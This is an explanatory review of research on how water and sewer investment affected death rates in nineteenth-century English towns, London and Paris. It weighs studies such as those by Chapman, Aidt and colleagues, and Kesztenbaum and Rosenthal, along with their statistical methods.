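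The government could have acted sooner. It provided cheap loans in the early 1870s, but the Treasury became worried about local debt. In 1879 it raised the interest rate on longer loans, and from then until 1897 it would not lend more than £100,000. Large towns could avoid the Board by paying for their own Act of Parliament, which let them issue bonds that investors could trade. Smaller towns generally had to wait until 1890, when a law let any urban authority issue such bonds with the approval of the Local Government Board.

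### Taxpayers and voters

Borrowing costs mattered so much because local people had to repay the loans. In an average English town, property taxes supplied about 60 per cent of non-loan revenue, and the central government gave no grants for waterworks or sewers. Chapman cites many studies that identify taxpayer opposition as a major cause of delay. House owners in Linz and landlords in Paris also resisted the cost.

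Cheap credit and taxpayer opposition are partly the same explanation, since a lower interest rate means a smaller tax increase for taxpayers to oppose. Chapman thinks historians have blamed stingy voters too much and the difficulty of raising money too little. Still, councils with strong support from their taxpayers could presumably have built even when borrowing at 4 per cent.

Whether taxpayers supported investment depended on who they were and what they would gain. In England, investment grew as more people got the vote, because the political elite had opposed the taxes. In many German towns, the wealthy kept control and still invested in sanitation. Gallardo-Albarrán describes the three-class voting system, under which the richest residents, who together paid a third of the taxes, chose a third of the council. In Essen, the head of the Krupp family alone elected a third of the council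 between 1886 and 1894. An industrialist like him paid a large share of the cost but also wanted healthy workers and a reliable water supply for industry.

In late nineteenth-century Germany, a concentration of income at the top made a town more likely to build waterworks. In Paris, where landlords gained little from connecting poor tenants, inequality reduced sewer connections. A rich elite may be willing to pay for the main pipes but not for connecting slum housing to them.

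These differences make it risky to apply the 35 per cent figure to Britain. The shopkeepers and small landlords who sat on many English councils employed few skilled workers, so they had less reason than German industrialists to respond to cholera by building. About 95 per cent of English towns with more than 10,000 people also already had waterworks by around 1880, compared with 42 per cent of the larger German towns. The effect in Britain was probably smaller, but nobody seems to have measured it.

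### A test for British or French towns

No comparable test appears to exist for either country. Kappner writes that researchers have only very recently begun to study cholera's role in public health with methods that go beyond single cities.

Much of the data for a British test exists. Davenport and colleagues have used town-level cholera deaths from 1832 and 1849 to study how the disease spread. Gallardo-Albarrán describes a 2023 study by Aidt and colleagues that tracks investment in water and sewers in English towns from 1845. A researcher could combine the two to test whether towns hit badly in 1849 invested more in each of the following years than towns of similar size, wealth and industry. The researcher would also need to check that the badly hit towns had not been building faster before the epidemic, though a series that starts in 1845 leaves only a few years for this.

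Water supply helped determine who got cholera, as Hull's new waterworks and Birmingham's clean springs show. The main problem with a simple comparison between cities would be that it mixes up the effect of cholera on investment with the effect of earlier investment on cholera. This was less of a problem in Germany in 1866, when few towns had waterworks.

A British study would therefore need its own source of random variation in cholera outbreaks, like the Prussian army. Weather is a possible source, since warm springs and wet summers can encourage cholera, but Kappner's German data suggest that it would not work very well. In places without safe water, the chance of an outbreak was about 6 per cent in a year with both a warm spring and a wet summer, and only about one percentage point lower if the spring was cool or the summer was dry.

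France may offer a better opportunity. The government's report on the 1854 epidemic gave figures for individual municipalities, and France was sending soldiers to the Crimean War that year. If troops on their way to the ports spread cholera, their routes could serve the same purpose as those of 1866. The researcher would also need to know when each town built its waterworks and sewers. The national committee that reviewed towns' water plans from 1884 may have left records of the later projects, but the dates for the thirty years after the epidemic would probably have to come from local archives.

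## Death rates in English towns and London

Harris and Hinde's *Sanitary investment and the decline of urban mortality in England and Wales* (2018) puts life expectancy at birth at about 41 years in the early 1840s and about 53 shortly before the First World War. Life expectancy barely changed in the fifty years before 1870, so most of the gain came after that. The rise began soon after the last cholera epidemic, in 1866, but cholera had killed too few people in an average year for its disappearance to explain much of the rise.

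Life expectancy stagnated for so long partly because people were moving into towns, which were less healthy than the countryside. About 35 per cent of the population lived in towns in 1801 and 79 per cent just before the First World War. If people lived to 45 on average in the country and 32 in towns, moving a quarter of the population from country to town would lower national life expectancy by about three years, even if neither place became less healthy.

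Historians disagree about whether the towns themselves also became deadlier between 1820 and 1850. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney argued that life expectancy fell sharply in northern industrial towns, where councils neglected basic services. Robert Woods thought that people moving to towns explained most of the mortality trend. Davenport and colleagues used cholera deaths to gauge how much sewage was in each town's water. They found that northern manufacturing towns did no worse than others, and that fast-growing towns were not at higher risk. If northern towns did become deadlier, sewage in the water was probably not the main reason.

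### The argument over diet and sanitation

Thomas McKeown made the best-known argument that sanitation was not the main cause of longer lives. In 1976 he listed five possible causes of the fall in deaths: weaker germs, stronger natural resistance, better medicine, better sanitation, and better diet and living standards. He thought only sanitation and living standards had made much difference before 1900, and then tried to separate their effects by type of disease.

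Airborne diseases such as tuberculosis accounted for about 44 per cent of the fall in deaths between 1848–54 and 1901. Diseases carried by water and food accounted for 33 per cent, and other causes for 23 per cent. McKeown assumed that sanitation could reduce only the diseases carried by water and food. Since airborne diseases accounted for more of the decline, he concluded that better nutrition had made people more resistant to infection.

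McKeown credits diet by elimination, without direct evidence about what people ate. His result also depends on the years chosen. The period 1848–54 included two cholera epidemics, which together killed about 73,000 people in England and Wales, or roughly 0.6 per 1,000 a year. The total death rate fell by about 4 or 5 per 1,000 over the half-century, so the absence of cholera accounts for more than a tenth of the decline McKeown was explaining. Starting from more ordinary years would reduce the share of the decline due to diseases carried by water and food, which would help his case.

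Szreter replied in 1988 that McKeown had underestimated the decline in those diseases and ignored how much rapid urban growth had damaged health. He also pointed out that local authorities asked the central government to approve only £11 million of loans for public works between 1858 and 1870, but borrowed £84 million between 1871 and 1897, when death rates were falling. Living standards were rising in the same decades, so the national figures cannot show how much public works contributed. Later researchers have therefore compared towns that invested at different times.

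### How the town studies work

Most of these comparisons use fixed-effects panel studies, the method behind the Stockholm study of filtered water. Aidt, Davenport and Gray (2022), in *New perspectives on the contribution of sanitary investments to mortality decline*, write the equation as

M(i,t) = α + β₁W(i,t−1) + β₂S(i,t−1) + γX(i,t) + η(i) + λ(t) + ε(i,t).

- M(i,t) is the death rate in town i during the five-year period t.
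- W(i,t−1) and S(i,t−1) are the value per person of the town's waterworks and sewers in the previous five years. The delay gives new works time to affect health, and makes it less likely that the deaths caused the investment.
- β₁ and β₂ are the effects the study is trying to estimate. If sewers save lives, β₂ is negative.
- X(i,t) stands for other things that change over time, such as the town's taxable property, birth rate, age mix and industries, and γ for their effects.
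- η(i) is a fixed amount for each town. It removes permanent differences, such as a damp site.
- λ(t) is an amount for each period that is the same in every town. It removes changes common to all of them, such as a national fall in food prices.
- α is a constant, and ε(i,t) is whatever the equation leaves unexplained.

The equation tests whether deaths fell faster than usual in a town after it had invested more than usual. For example, life expectancy in the 1860s was much the same in Hull and Sunderland, if anything slightly lower in Hull. By the 1890s it was three years higher in Hull, which had invested £6.6 per person in sanitary and other public works, compared with £3.2 in Sunderland. A single pair of towns could differ for many reasons, so the studies average over as many towns as possible.

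The method cannot separate the effect of the investment from the effects of other local changes made at the same time. A council that had just built a sewer might also have hired more health inspectors or cleared a slum, and the estimated effect of the sewer would then include the lives saved by those measures.

### Chapman's estimates from town debts

*The contribution of infrastructure investment to Britain's urban mortality decline 1861-1900* (Chapman, 2018) gives the highest estimate, using the debts of about 900 towns. Towns borrowed to pay for nearly all their large works, so debt per person is a rough measure of how much they had built.

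After allowing for permanent differences between places, Chapman found that more town debt was associated with lower death rates. Investment explained about 30 per cent of the fall in urban death rates between 1861 and 1900, with different versions of the test giving between 18 and 35 per cent. Without that adjustment, towns with more debt had higher death rates, most likely because unhealthy towns had more reason to build.

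These figures could be too low. If councils built sewers when they expected deaths to rise, the sewers might have prevented the rise without seeming to lower the death rate. Chapman therefore used each district's debt in the previous decade as an instrumental variable, which raised the estimate to between 45 and 60 per cent.

The 60 per cent figure is not very reliable. The method is valid only if past debt affects present deaths solely through the works it paid for. But a bad decade for health could both lead a town to borrow and leave its people sicker in the next. Chapman acknowledges this problem and advises against relying on the precise figure.

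The calculation also seems to compare all the debt towns had in the 1890s with the fall in deaths since the 1860s. Some of that debt must have paid for works that already existed in the 1860s, which cannot explain a later fall. If so, even the 30 per cent estimate is somewhat too high.

Two checks make the basic result more convincing. Investment had no apparent effect on deaths in childbirth or from violence, which sewers should not affect. For 1871–90, Chapman could also separate the urban and rural parts of each district. Town investment was linked to fewer summer deaths from cholera, diarrhoea and fever in the urban parts, but not in the rural parts. A mild summer or better local knowledge of hygiene would probably have reduced deaths in both.

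Chapman also found that investment explained roughly all of the fall in cholera, typhoid and diarrhoea deaths after 1871, and between 16 and 30 per cent of the fall in deaths from airborne diseases. The second result matters because McKeown's argument assumed that sanitation could not affect airborne disease. It plausibly could, since a study of Chicago found that people who survived typhoid were more likely to die of other causes in the next few years, and slum clearance may have reduced overcrowding. But the results for particular diseases are uncertain, because a method that gives less weight to extreme cases shows no effect even on waterborne deaths.

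### Loans that did not match the deaths

Harris and Hinde doubted that the link between investment and deaths was so regular. They collected records of the loans that Parliament and government departments had approved for towns outside London from 1817 to 1914, including those in more than a thousand local Acts. They then looked at 13 districts that Woods had singled out for their success in public health.

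The table shows six of these districts. It gives deaths per 1,000 people from cholera, diarrhoea, dysentery, typhoid and typhus, and the total loans per person, in 1900 prices, approved for water and other health purposes from 1851 to 1880.

| District | Deaths, 1861–70 | Deaths, 1881–90 | Fall | Loans per person, 1851–80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester | 4.31 | 1.49 | 65% | £14.85 |
| Liverpool | 6.08 | 2.13 | 65% | £9.39 |
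| Salford | 3.80 | 1.90 | 50% | £6.43 |
| Leeds | 3.78 | 1.45 | 62% | £5.83 |
| Neath | 2.79 | 0.64 | 77% | £1.49 |
| Walsall | 3.09 | 1.36 | 56% | £0.50 |
| England and Wales outside London | 1.93 | 0.90 | 53% | £3.00 |

The Welsh town of Neath had the largest fall in its death rate after borrowing very little, while Salford borrowed about twice the national average and did slightly worse than the country as a whole. Harris and Hinde concluded that loans and deaths were not consistently related, but they did not claim that the works were useless.

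This simple comparison could easily miss a real effect. Some towns needed to spend far more than others to get clean water, and 13 districts chosen because they did well are not a fair sample. The death counts also include typhus, which lice spread, because officials did not list it separately from typhoid until 1869. Typhus had almost disappeared from the large towns by 1890, and its decline may have had little to do with waterworks.

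In a companion study, Hinde and Harris found that death rates fell in rural districts too, and that tuberculosis declined at similar rates in town and country. This is a more serious problem for the view that sanitation was the main cause. Rural districts borrowed very little, so something else must have been making people healthier. Investment may still have helped towns, since the fixed-effects method removes any improvement common to all of them. But the rural decline makes it hard to believe that investment explains most of the fall in death rates.

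### Debt, loans and the value of the works

The studies also disagree because they measure investment differently. Suppose a council gets permission in 1870 to borrow £100,000, spends it on a sewer in 1873, and repays it in equal instalments over the next 30 years. Harris and Hinde would record £100,000 in 1870, three years before the council spent the money. Chapman would record the outstanding debt, which would fall to £60,000 by 1885 and to nothing by 1903, although the sewer still worked just as well.

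Debt also includes borrowing for things unrelated to health, such as gasworks, trams and town halls. Harris and Hinde could usually tell what each approved loan was for, but not whether the council ever took it out or spent the money.

Aidt and colleagues instead estimated the value of the works that each town had built. If K is the value of its sewers per person, I is the new investment in a year and δ is the share that wears out, then

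K this year = K last year + I − δ × K last year.

They set δ to zero because councils paid for maintenance out of ordinary spending. In the example, K would rise by £100,000 (divided by the population) in 1873 and stay there. This measure is closer to what matters for health, but it still has flaws. For example, Birmingham's purchase of its private waterworks in 1876 counted as a large investment, although it did not immediately make the water cleaner.

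Deaths were also hard to measure, because officials usually published them for registration districts, which often combined a town with the villages around it. A district's death rate could therefore hide an improvement in the town. Aidt and colleagues avoided this problem by using weekly death counts that followed town boundaries. These existed from 1870, but only for London and the 16 largest other towns. Five of the 16 had private waterworks throughout, so the main analysis covers only the other 11.

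In these 11 towns, sewers explained about 13 per cent of the fall in the total death rate between 1880 and 1909. Adding waterworks raised this to about 17 per cent, but the extra 4 points are highly uncertain because the estimated effect of waterworks alone could not be distinguished from zero.

Aidt and colleagues also repeated Chapman's test on the 16 towns. For 1871–1900, debt explained only about 10 per cent of the decline, and the result could easily have been due to chance. When they added the 1860s, the share rose to 35 per cent, close to Chapman's main estimate. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether the 1860s are included, and the debt figures for that decade begin only in 1867.

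Early waterworks may have saved many lives, or the 1860s may have been an unusually bad baseline. That decade included the cholera of 1866 and a slump in the Lancashire cotton towns, where life expectancy dipped. In Liverpool, deaths from cholera, typhoid and similar diseases rose from 4.28 per 1,000 in the 1850s to 6.08 in the 1860s. If towns that had suffered badly also borrowed heavily afterwards, some of their natural recovery would look like the result of investment.

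Aidt and colleagues tested for an early effect using Harris and Hinde's data on water loans for Liverpool, Manchester, Salford and Leeds. Between 1845 and 1884, investment in water explained 39 per cent of the fall in infant mortality and about 18 per cent of the rise in life expectancy at birth. It had no clear effect on life expectancy at age 15, and its effect on infants had nearly vanished by the late 1880s.

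That is the opposite of what one would expect from cholera and typhoid, which killed many adults, while infants seldom drank untreated water. More plentiful water could have helped infants indirectly if families washed more, but the result may also be wrong, since it comes from only four towns.

### Why sewers needed water

Sewers seem to have saved more lives in towns that had also invested heavily in water. Aidt and colleagues tested this by letting the effect of sewers in their equation vary with water investment. In a town with average water investment (about £5 per person), spending an extra £0.77 per person on sewers was associated with roughly 0.6 fewer deaths per 1,000 people a year. In a town with more than £8 per person invested in water, the same extra spending was associated with about 1.7 fewer deaths. Where water investment was very low, more sewers had no visible benefit.

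The likely reason is that flush toilets need plenty of water inside the house. Without a flush toilet, a family kept using a privy, and its waste stayed in a pit or pail near the kitchen even if a new sewer ran under the street. Paris had a similar problem before 1886. Flush toilets were still not universal in England in 1911.

This explanation makes sense, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker than it first appears. Under a stricter test designed for small numbers of towns, a pattern this strong would turn up about one time in five even if water made no difference to sewers. When Aidt and colleagues included all 16 towns, the probability fell to about one in eleven.

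The main result for sewers passes the stricter test. However, sewers should save lives mostly by preventing faecal–oral diseases, and Aidt and colleagues found no clear effect on deaths from diarrhoea or typhoid, or on infant mortality. The sample may be too small to detect one. The main result may also be due to a factor they left out. They estimate that such a factor would have to matter about 1.1 times as much as everything they allowed for to explain the result away, which seems a lot but is not impossible.

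### Town-owned waterworks

Many towns took over private waterworks in the late nineteenth century. *Who Should Own and Control Urban Water Systems?* (Beach, Troesken and Tynan, 2016) used yearly deaths in England and Wales from 1869 to 1910 to study the effects. It concentrated on typhoid because the disease was a good sign of dirty water. A takeover could take decades to arrange, so the timing depended partly on luck. Birmingham, for example, had permission from 1851 but did not complete its purchase until 1876.

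Typhoid deaths fell by about 19 per cent after a town took over its waterworks from a private company, while deaths from measles, whooping cough, violence and other causes unrelated to water did not clearly change. Towns could borrow more cheaply than private companies, which probably helped them repair and extend old works.

The 19 per cent figure depends on typhoid rates before the takeover. Over the previous ten years, typhoid had typically risen by about 2 per cent a year compared with other towns. The fall seems to have roughly cancelled that rise, so a simple before-and-after comparison shows almost no change. Typhoid might also have fallen anyway after an unusually bad period. When Beach and colleagues allowed for recent typhoid rates, the estimated fall was about 13 per cent.

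They also found that councils in towns with persistently high typhoid were more likely to buy their waterworks within the next few years, but a single large typhoid epidemic made no clear difference. Persistent disease appears to have influenced councils more than a sudden outbreak did, at least by this period.

The effect on longevity was small. In the 1870s typhoid killed about 0.32 people per 1,000 each year, so a 19 per cent fall would have prevented about 0.06 deaths per 1,000 a year. The total death rate was more than 300 times that reduction, so it is not surprising that Aidt and colleagues found no link between public ownership of waterworks and total deaths.

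### Constant supply in London

By 1856 most Londoners had filtered river water, but their taps usually ran for only part of the day. Families therefore stored water in cisterns, which were often dirty and uncovered. When the pressure in the pipes dropped, polluted groundwater or leaking sewage could also seep in through cracks.

A law of 1871 pushed the companies to supply water all day. *What are the Health Benefits of a Constant Water Supply?* (Troesken, Tynan and Yang, 2021) reports that the share of homes with constant supply rose from under 20 per cent in 1871 to nearly 100 per cent in 1910. Progress was uneven because constant pressure would make old plumbing burst or leak, and landlords did not want to replace it. New fittings cost about £8 in the 1860s. In 1883 a magistrate fined one landlord £10 for bad plumbing that wasted more than 5,000 gallons a day from a single house.

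Troesken and colleagues compared 20 districts from 1860 to 1910. No records show which homes in each district had constant supply, so they estimated the share from the water companies' totals. In Camberwell, for example, one company served 67 per cent of residents, another 20 per cent and a third 13 per cent, so the district's figure was the average of the three companies' figures, weighted by those percentages.

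Each additional percentage point of homes with constant water supply reduced deaths from cholera, typhoid, diarrhoea and dysentery by 0.3 to 0.6 per cent. Deaths from whooping cough and violence did not change. Wealth is unlikely to explain the fall, because some of the poorest districts, in East London, got constant supply first.

The study's summary attributes about a fifth of the fall in waterborne deaths to constant supply, but the main text gives 27 to 40 per cent. The higher figures match the estimated effect of one percentage point (0.34 or 0.5 per cent) multiplied by the 80-point increase. That product is the reduction in the death rate, not a share of the total decline, so a fifth is probably the safer figure.

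These deaths occurred even though London had already moved its water intakes to cleaner sources and built filters. A town could follow every rule about where its water came from and still deliver contaminated water to the tap.

### Why infant diarrhoea outlasted cholera

Faecal–oral diseases declined at very different times. The table sets national trends beside the figures from Ewald's survey of outbreaks.

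| Disease | Deaths among people infected | Outbreaks carried by water | When deaths fell in England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cholera | 16% | 83% | Almost none after 1866 |
| Dysentery (most severe type) | 7.5% | 80% | Very few by the 1870s |
| Typhoid | 6% | 74% | 1870s and early 1880s, then again after about 1900 |
| Diarrhoea from milder bacteria | Under 0.1% | 2–20% | Some fall in the 1870s and 1880s, but mostly after 1900 |

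The deadliest infections depended most on water. Early steps such as filtering river water or piping water from the hills could therefore prevent many deaths, even before most houses had a tap. Later spending on the supply often made water easier to get, or kept up with a growing population, without making the water much safer.

Typhoid's decline stalled in the 1880s, perhaps because water was no longer the main way it spread. Outbreaks increasingly came from milk, ice cream and shellfish, which waterworks could not make safe.

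Diarrhoea killed far more people than typhoid. By 1875 it caused about 80 per cent of deaths from faecal–oral diseases, mostly among infants. Few people who caught the milder bacteria died, but a great many caught them, and babies were much more vulnerable than the average in the table suggests. These infections spread mainly through dirty hands, food and probably flies, so a baby could still catch them in a home with clean drinking water if there was an open privy near the milk.

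The effect of the weather supports the same explanation. Diarrhoea deaths rose and fell together from year to year in all 16 large towns, whatever each town had spent on its works, and a run of hot, dry summers in the 1890s pushed them up everywhere. Death rates among older children and adults had already fallen by then, but infants benefited little before 1900.

Officials had noticed part of this pattern much earlier. Davenport and colleagues mention a government survey of towns that had improved their water and drains between about 1845 and 1865. It found large reductions in typhoid but unclear results for diarrhoea. Water quality in many towns therefore probably began to improve before the spending boom of the 1870s, which may explain why cholera declined so early.

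### How many years of life the works added

Water and sewers explain 13 to 30 per cent of the fall in urban deaths, according to the most defensible estimates. If the same share applied to the national fall in the death rate, from 22 to 18 per 1,000 between 1851 and 1900, they would account for about 0.5 to 1.2 fewer deaths per 1,000 people a year. That would be roughly three to seven times as many lives as cholera took in an average year between 1831 and 1866.

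The same shares of the 12-year rise in life expectancy would be 1.5 to 3.5 years, and two years is a reasonable guess. The conversion is rough because preventing an infant's death adds far more to life expectancy than preventing an old person's. The estimates also come from towns, and works in towns did less for people in the countryside. Chapman's 60 per cent would imply about seven years, which is hard to reconcile with the improvement in rural areas.

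The number could still be too low. A town that treated its sewage mainly helped people downstream, and a comparison between towns does not measure that benefit. Rough measures of investment also tend to make real effects look smaller. But councils that built sewers probably did other useful things at the same time, which would make the effect of the works look larger.

The evidence that the works saved lives is much stronger than the evidence that they added two years to life expectancy. The fall in typhoid after takeovers and the results from London's constant water supply come from different places and methods, and both suggest that the works saved lives. The estimated gain was larger in Paris, where researchers could measure sewer connections directly.

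Towns also had to keep spending to keep their gains. Birmingham's wells had supplied good water for most of the century, but the city outgrew them and had to bring water from Wales. The new supply was no cleaner, so it would not have lowered the death rate, but without it people in Birmingham would probably have drunk worse water than their grandparents did.

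## Life expectancy in Paris neighbourhoods

In the early 1880s, people in the healthiest neighbourhoods of Paris could expect to live about 13 years longer than other Parisians, while life expectancy in the unhealthiest ones was about seven years below the city average. Kesztenbaum and Rosenthal used such differences to estimate how much the sewers lengthened lives. The city's statistical office recorded how many buildings in each neighbourhood had a direct sewer connection. This is better evidence than spending on sewers, the usual measure for English towns, because spending doesn't show whether buildings were connected.

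### How the study works

The data cover all 80 neighbourhoods for each year from 1885 to 1913, a total of 2,320 observations. By 1885 most homes already received spring water, so the study can measure what sewers added to a fairly good water supply, but not the earlier effect of the water itself.

Kesztenbaum and Rosenthal calculated life expectancy from age one because they had no usable figures for infants. Until late in the century, many middle- and working-class families sent their newborns to wet nurses outside the city, and the babies who died there did not appear in the death count for their parents' neighbourhood.

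Nobody recorded incomes by neighbourhood either, so the study uses average rents instead, taken from tax registers of households that paid more than 300 francs a year in rent. About two-thirds of households paid less than that, but average rents in the registers were closely correlated with the averages for all households in four property censuses (at least 0.97). They were also correlated with a rough estimate of incomes in the city's 20 districts (0.84). Rents are therefore a good guide to which neighbourhoods were richer, but it is less clear that they show how quickly each one was getting richer, which matters more for this method.

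The equation is

L(i,t) = α + βC(i,t) + γR(i,t) + δ(i) + λ(t) + ε(i,t).

L(i,t) is life expectancy at age one in neighbourhood i in year t, C(i,t) is the share of buildings with a direct connection, and R(i,t) is the average rent. The term δ(i) removes permanent differences between neighbourhoods, and λ(t) removes changes common to all of them. The English studies make the same two adjustments.

### About one year for every 28 points

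The table shows the gain in life expectancy associated with a rise of 28 percentage points in the share of connected buildings, for example from 32 to 60 per cent. By the usual standard, an estimate is statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error. The last column applies each estimate to the whole rise in Paris, from almost zero in 1885 to 68 per cent in 1913.

| Version of the test | Years gained per 28 points | Standard error | Years gained from 0 to 68% |
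|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustments | 3.9 | 0.2 | 9.5 |
| Permanent differences and city-wide changes removed | 1.3 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| The same, with rents included | 1.0 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| The same, with a separate trend for each neighbourhood | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| With rents, using connections in adjoining neighbourhoods | 1.3 | 0.7 | 3.2 |

The unadjusted figure is far too high because landlords in rich neighbourhoods, where people already lived longer, connected their buildings first. The second and third rows are the main results. A 68-point rise is 2.43 times as large as a 28-point rise, so the unrounded estimates of 1.33 and 1.01 years become about 3.2 and 2.5 years. With rents included, the gain could plausibly be anywhere between five months and four and a half years.

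This calculation assumes that each additional connection did the same amount of good. Kesztenbaum and Rosenthal tested this assumption by grouping the observations by connection rate. Life expectancy was 0.7 years higher in neighbourhoods where 20 to 40 per cent of buildings had a connection than in those where less than 20 per cent did. The difference from this lowest group was 1.7 years at 40 to 60 per cent, 2.4 at 60 to 80 per cent and 2.0 above 80 per cent. The 2.4-year gain is close to the 2.5 years in the table, so the assumption does not seem to distort the result much.

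An earlier version of the paper, Kesztenbaum and Rosenthal's *Income versus Sanitation; Mortality Decline in Paris, 1880-1914* (2014), put the gain in life expectancy from a similar rise in connections at two years, about twice the published figure with rents included.

One estimate in the published article also looks too high. According to the article, life expectancy in poor districts would have been three years higher if they had reached their 1928 connection rates by 1900, with more than three-quarters of buildings connected instead of about a quarter. At 1.0 year per 28 percentage points, a 50-point rise would add only about 1.8 years.

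### Could something else explain the gain?

As in the English towns, deaths might have affected sewer connections as well as connections affecting deaths. If typhoid outbreaks made tenants demand connections, the sewers would look less useful than they were. Kesztenbaum and Rosenthal therefore used an instrumental variable, the average connection rate in adjoining neighbourhoods one year earlier. It predicts connections well because neighbourhoods tended to follow each other, but an outbreak in one neighbourhood cannot have changed how many landlords in adjoining ones had connected their buildings the year before.

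The estimate rose from 1.0 to 1.3 years, as it should if outbreaks had been hiding some of the benefit. But the standard error also rose, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Kesztenbaum and Rosenthal argue that this test also accounts for changes in hygiene, because they see no reason for these to spread between adjoining neighbourhoods. This is hard to accept, since they think sewer connections spread partly because people in adjoining neighbourhoods learned about the benefits at the same rate. People could have learned to boil milk or wash their hands in the same way.

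In another check, the researchers randomly shuffled the neighbourhoods' sewer connection histories 500 times. On average, the shuffled histories showed no effect on life expectancy. The sewers therefore probably did not just coincide with a general improvement across Paris, but something else that spread through the city in the same order could still explain the result.

The most demanding test gives each neighbourhood its own linear trend. Unlike the main equation, it can allow for life expectancy that would have risen at different rates without sewers, for example by 0.2 years annually in one neighbourhood and 0.3 in another. But sewer connections also rose fairly steadily almost everywhere, so the trends absorb most of the information about sewers and leave only small departures from each line. The estimate fell only from 1.0 to 0.9 years, but its standard error grew from 0.4 to 0.7, and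 it was no longer statistically significant.

The loss of significance means that the data cannot distinguish the effect of sewers from that of some other factor that improved steadily in the same neighbourhoods. It does not show that sewers had no effect. Kesztenbaum and Rosenthal consider such a factor highly unlikely, since it would have to follow the sewers closely without following rents. This seems too confident, because tuberculosis may have followed roughly that pattern.

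### Ages and infants

Young children gained the most. A rise of 28 points in sewer connections was associated with 27 per cent fewer deaths among boys aged one to four and 19 per cent fewer among girls. For people aged 40 to 59 the fall was only 7 or 8 per cent, and there was no clear effect after 60. We would expect this pattern if sewers prevented gut infections, which are particularly dangerous to small children.

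Sewers also seem to have helped girls aged 5 to 19 more than boys that age. Kesztenbaum and Rosenthal suggest that girls did more housework and so handled more dirty water. This is reasonable, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Leaving out infants probably understates the sewers' benefit, which was largest at the youngest ages measured. The missing benefit may not be very large, though, because babies with wet nurses in the countryside did not live near the Parisian cesspits that the sewers replaced, and English infants gained little from better sanitation before 1900.

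Data on causes of death give the result some support. In the neighbourhoods that connected early, typhoid, cholera and diarrhoea caused 4 to 5 per cent of deaths between 1885 and 1894 and about 1 per cent in 1913. In those that connected late, the share was 10 to 14 per cent before 1894 and about half that by 1913.

These shares are rather small to explain the fall in child deaths, even if young children died of diarrhoea more often than adults. Either the sewers also reduced deaths from other diseases, perhaps because children with fewer gut infections were stronger, or the estimate includes some benefit from other improvements.

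### Tuberculosis and the longer rise

The gain from sewers was modest compared with later gains. In *Life and Death in a Changing City*, Bonnet, Torres and colleagues (2025) sorted Parisian deaths from 1890 to 1949 by cause. Life expectancy at age one rose by nearly 25 years over that period.

Most of the gain came from the decline of infectious disease, but published estimates of its share differ. The article's abstract gives 60 to 70 per cent. *Paris* (Bonnet, Meslé and colleagues, 2025), a summary for general readers, gives 80 per cent, or almost 20 years. *Life expectancy in Paris since the late nineteenth century*, a page from France's national institute for demographic research (INED), gives the same figure. The summary attributes eight years for men and six for women to tuberculosis, about five to bronchitis and pneumonia, and about 2.5 to diphtheria. These add up to 15.5 years for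 men and 13.5 for women, so other infections, such as measles, must account for the rest. The article's figure may be lower because it classifies some causes differently.

Sewers do not directly prevent any of the diseases on that list. According to the summary, better drinking water caused the fall in diphtheria in the 1890s, but this is doubtful because diphtheria spreads mainly through coughs and close contact. The new anti-diphtheria serum, also mentioned in the summary, is a more likely cause.

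Tuberculosis declined mostly after the First World War. By then most buildings were already connected to sewers, so new connections cannot explain much of that decline. Bonnet and colleagues list better nutrition, rising incomes, a vaccine and a register of unhealthy buildings among the possible causes. Antibiotics came too late to have much effect before 1950.

Tuberculosis may also have affected the sewer estimate. In the 1890s its death rate in the ten poorest neighbourhoods was 3.5 times that in the ten richest, and by 1910 it was 4.5 times as high, because the disease had declined faster in wealthy areas. Landlords in those areas were also the first to connect their buildings to the sewers. Some of the gain in life expectancy attributed to sewers could therefore have come from less crowded rooms and better food. Including rents in the estimate should remove part of this problem, but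 only if rents changed along with living conditions.

Sewers probably still made a substantial difference before the First World War. In 1872 life expectancy at age one in Paris was 43.5 for boys and 44.8 for girls, and by 1913 it had passed 52 for both sexes combined. A gain of 2.5 to 3.2 years from sewers would be 30 to 40 per cent of that rise, but at most about an eighth of the 25 years gained by 1950.

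Life expectancy in Paris also stayed below the national average for a long time. At the end of the nineteenth century, the gap was about ten years for men and eight for women. Women's life expectancy in Paris overtook that in the rest of France only in the early 1990s, and men's in the 2000s. Much of rural France had no sewers in 1900, so living somewhere uncrowded evidently did more for health than having modern pipes in a crowded place.

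### Other French cities

The best-known study of earlier improvements in French cities is *Urban French mortality in the nineteenth century*, which the demographers Samuel Preston and Etienne van de Walle published in 1978. They followed death rates from 1816 to 1906 in the départements that contained Paris, Lyon and Marseille, and attributed the differences to each city's water quality and sewage disposal.

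Kesztenbaum and Rosenthal found strong cohort effects in Paris, meaning that death rates varied with people's year of birth and not only with the calendar year. Clean water could produce this pattern if children who escaped repeated gut infections grew into healthier adults. Better food in childhood could also produce it, and they point out that the study could not separate the two explanations.

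Its evidence on sanitation was also weak. According to van Poppel and van der Heijden's review *The effects of water supply on infant and childhood mortality* (1997), Preston and van de Walle had no measurements of water quality or sewage disposal. They relied on impressions from people at the time and on historians' accounts of public works.

The World Bank's *World Development Report* (1992) used French cities to argue that better water and sanitation had a "revolutionary" effect on health. It states that life expectancy in these cities rose from about 32 years in 1850 to about 45 in 1900, and that the timing closely matched improvements in water supply and sewage disposal. As in England, the timing alone cannot show how much of the 13-year rise came from these improvements. The 1850 figure may also exaggerate the rise if it includes deaths from the 1849 cholera epidemic.

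Even the date of an improvement can be hard to settle. In 1847 Marseille got a canal from the river Durance, which brought in much more water. But *An Endless Sediment Story* (Maughan, 2015) describes the water as often so full of sediment that it was difficult to use. The city started its sanitation works only in the 1890s, and efficient mechanical filters arrived in 1934. A fall in deaths at almost any time in that period would have followed one improvement or another.

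The evidence on typhoid is clearer in Rennes, where the disease's share of deaths suddenly fell by more than half after the city introduced a public water supply. Van Poppel and van der Heijden give the date as 1833, probably a misprint for 1883. The drop is good evidence that the new supply prevented typhoid, but nobody used it to estimate how much longer people in Rennes lived.

A comparison within one town can also mislead when it does not follow the same places over time. Van Poppel and van der Heijden describe a study of Sundsvall in Sweden, where about half the population got piped water after 1879. Among 1,319 babies born there between 1880 and 1887, fewer died in the areas with pipes. However, the difference came from airborne infections rather than diseases of the gut, and doctors at the time blamed those infections on overcrowding in working-class homes. The Paris study is much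 less prone to this error.

In other French towns, connecting toilets to sewers probably saved lives where people already had plenty of clean water, with young children gaining the most. The Paris estimate is a poor guide for towns where people still drank from polluted wells or rivers, and it excludes any harm to people downstream of the sewer outfalls.

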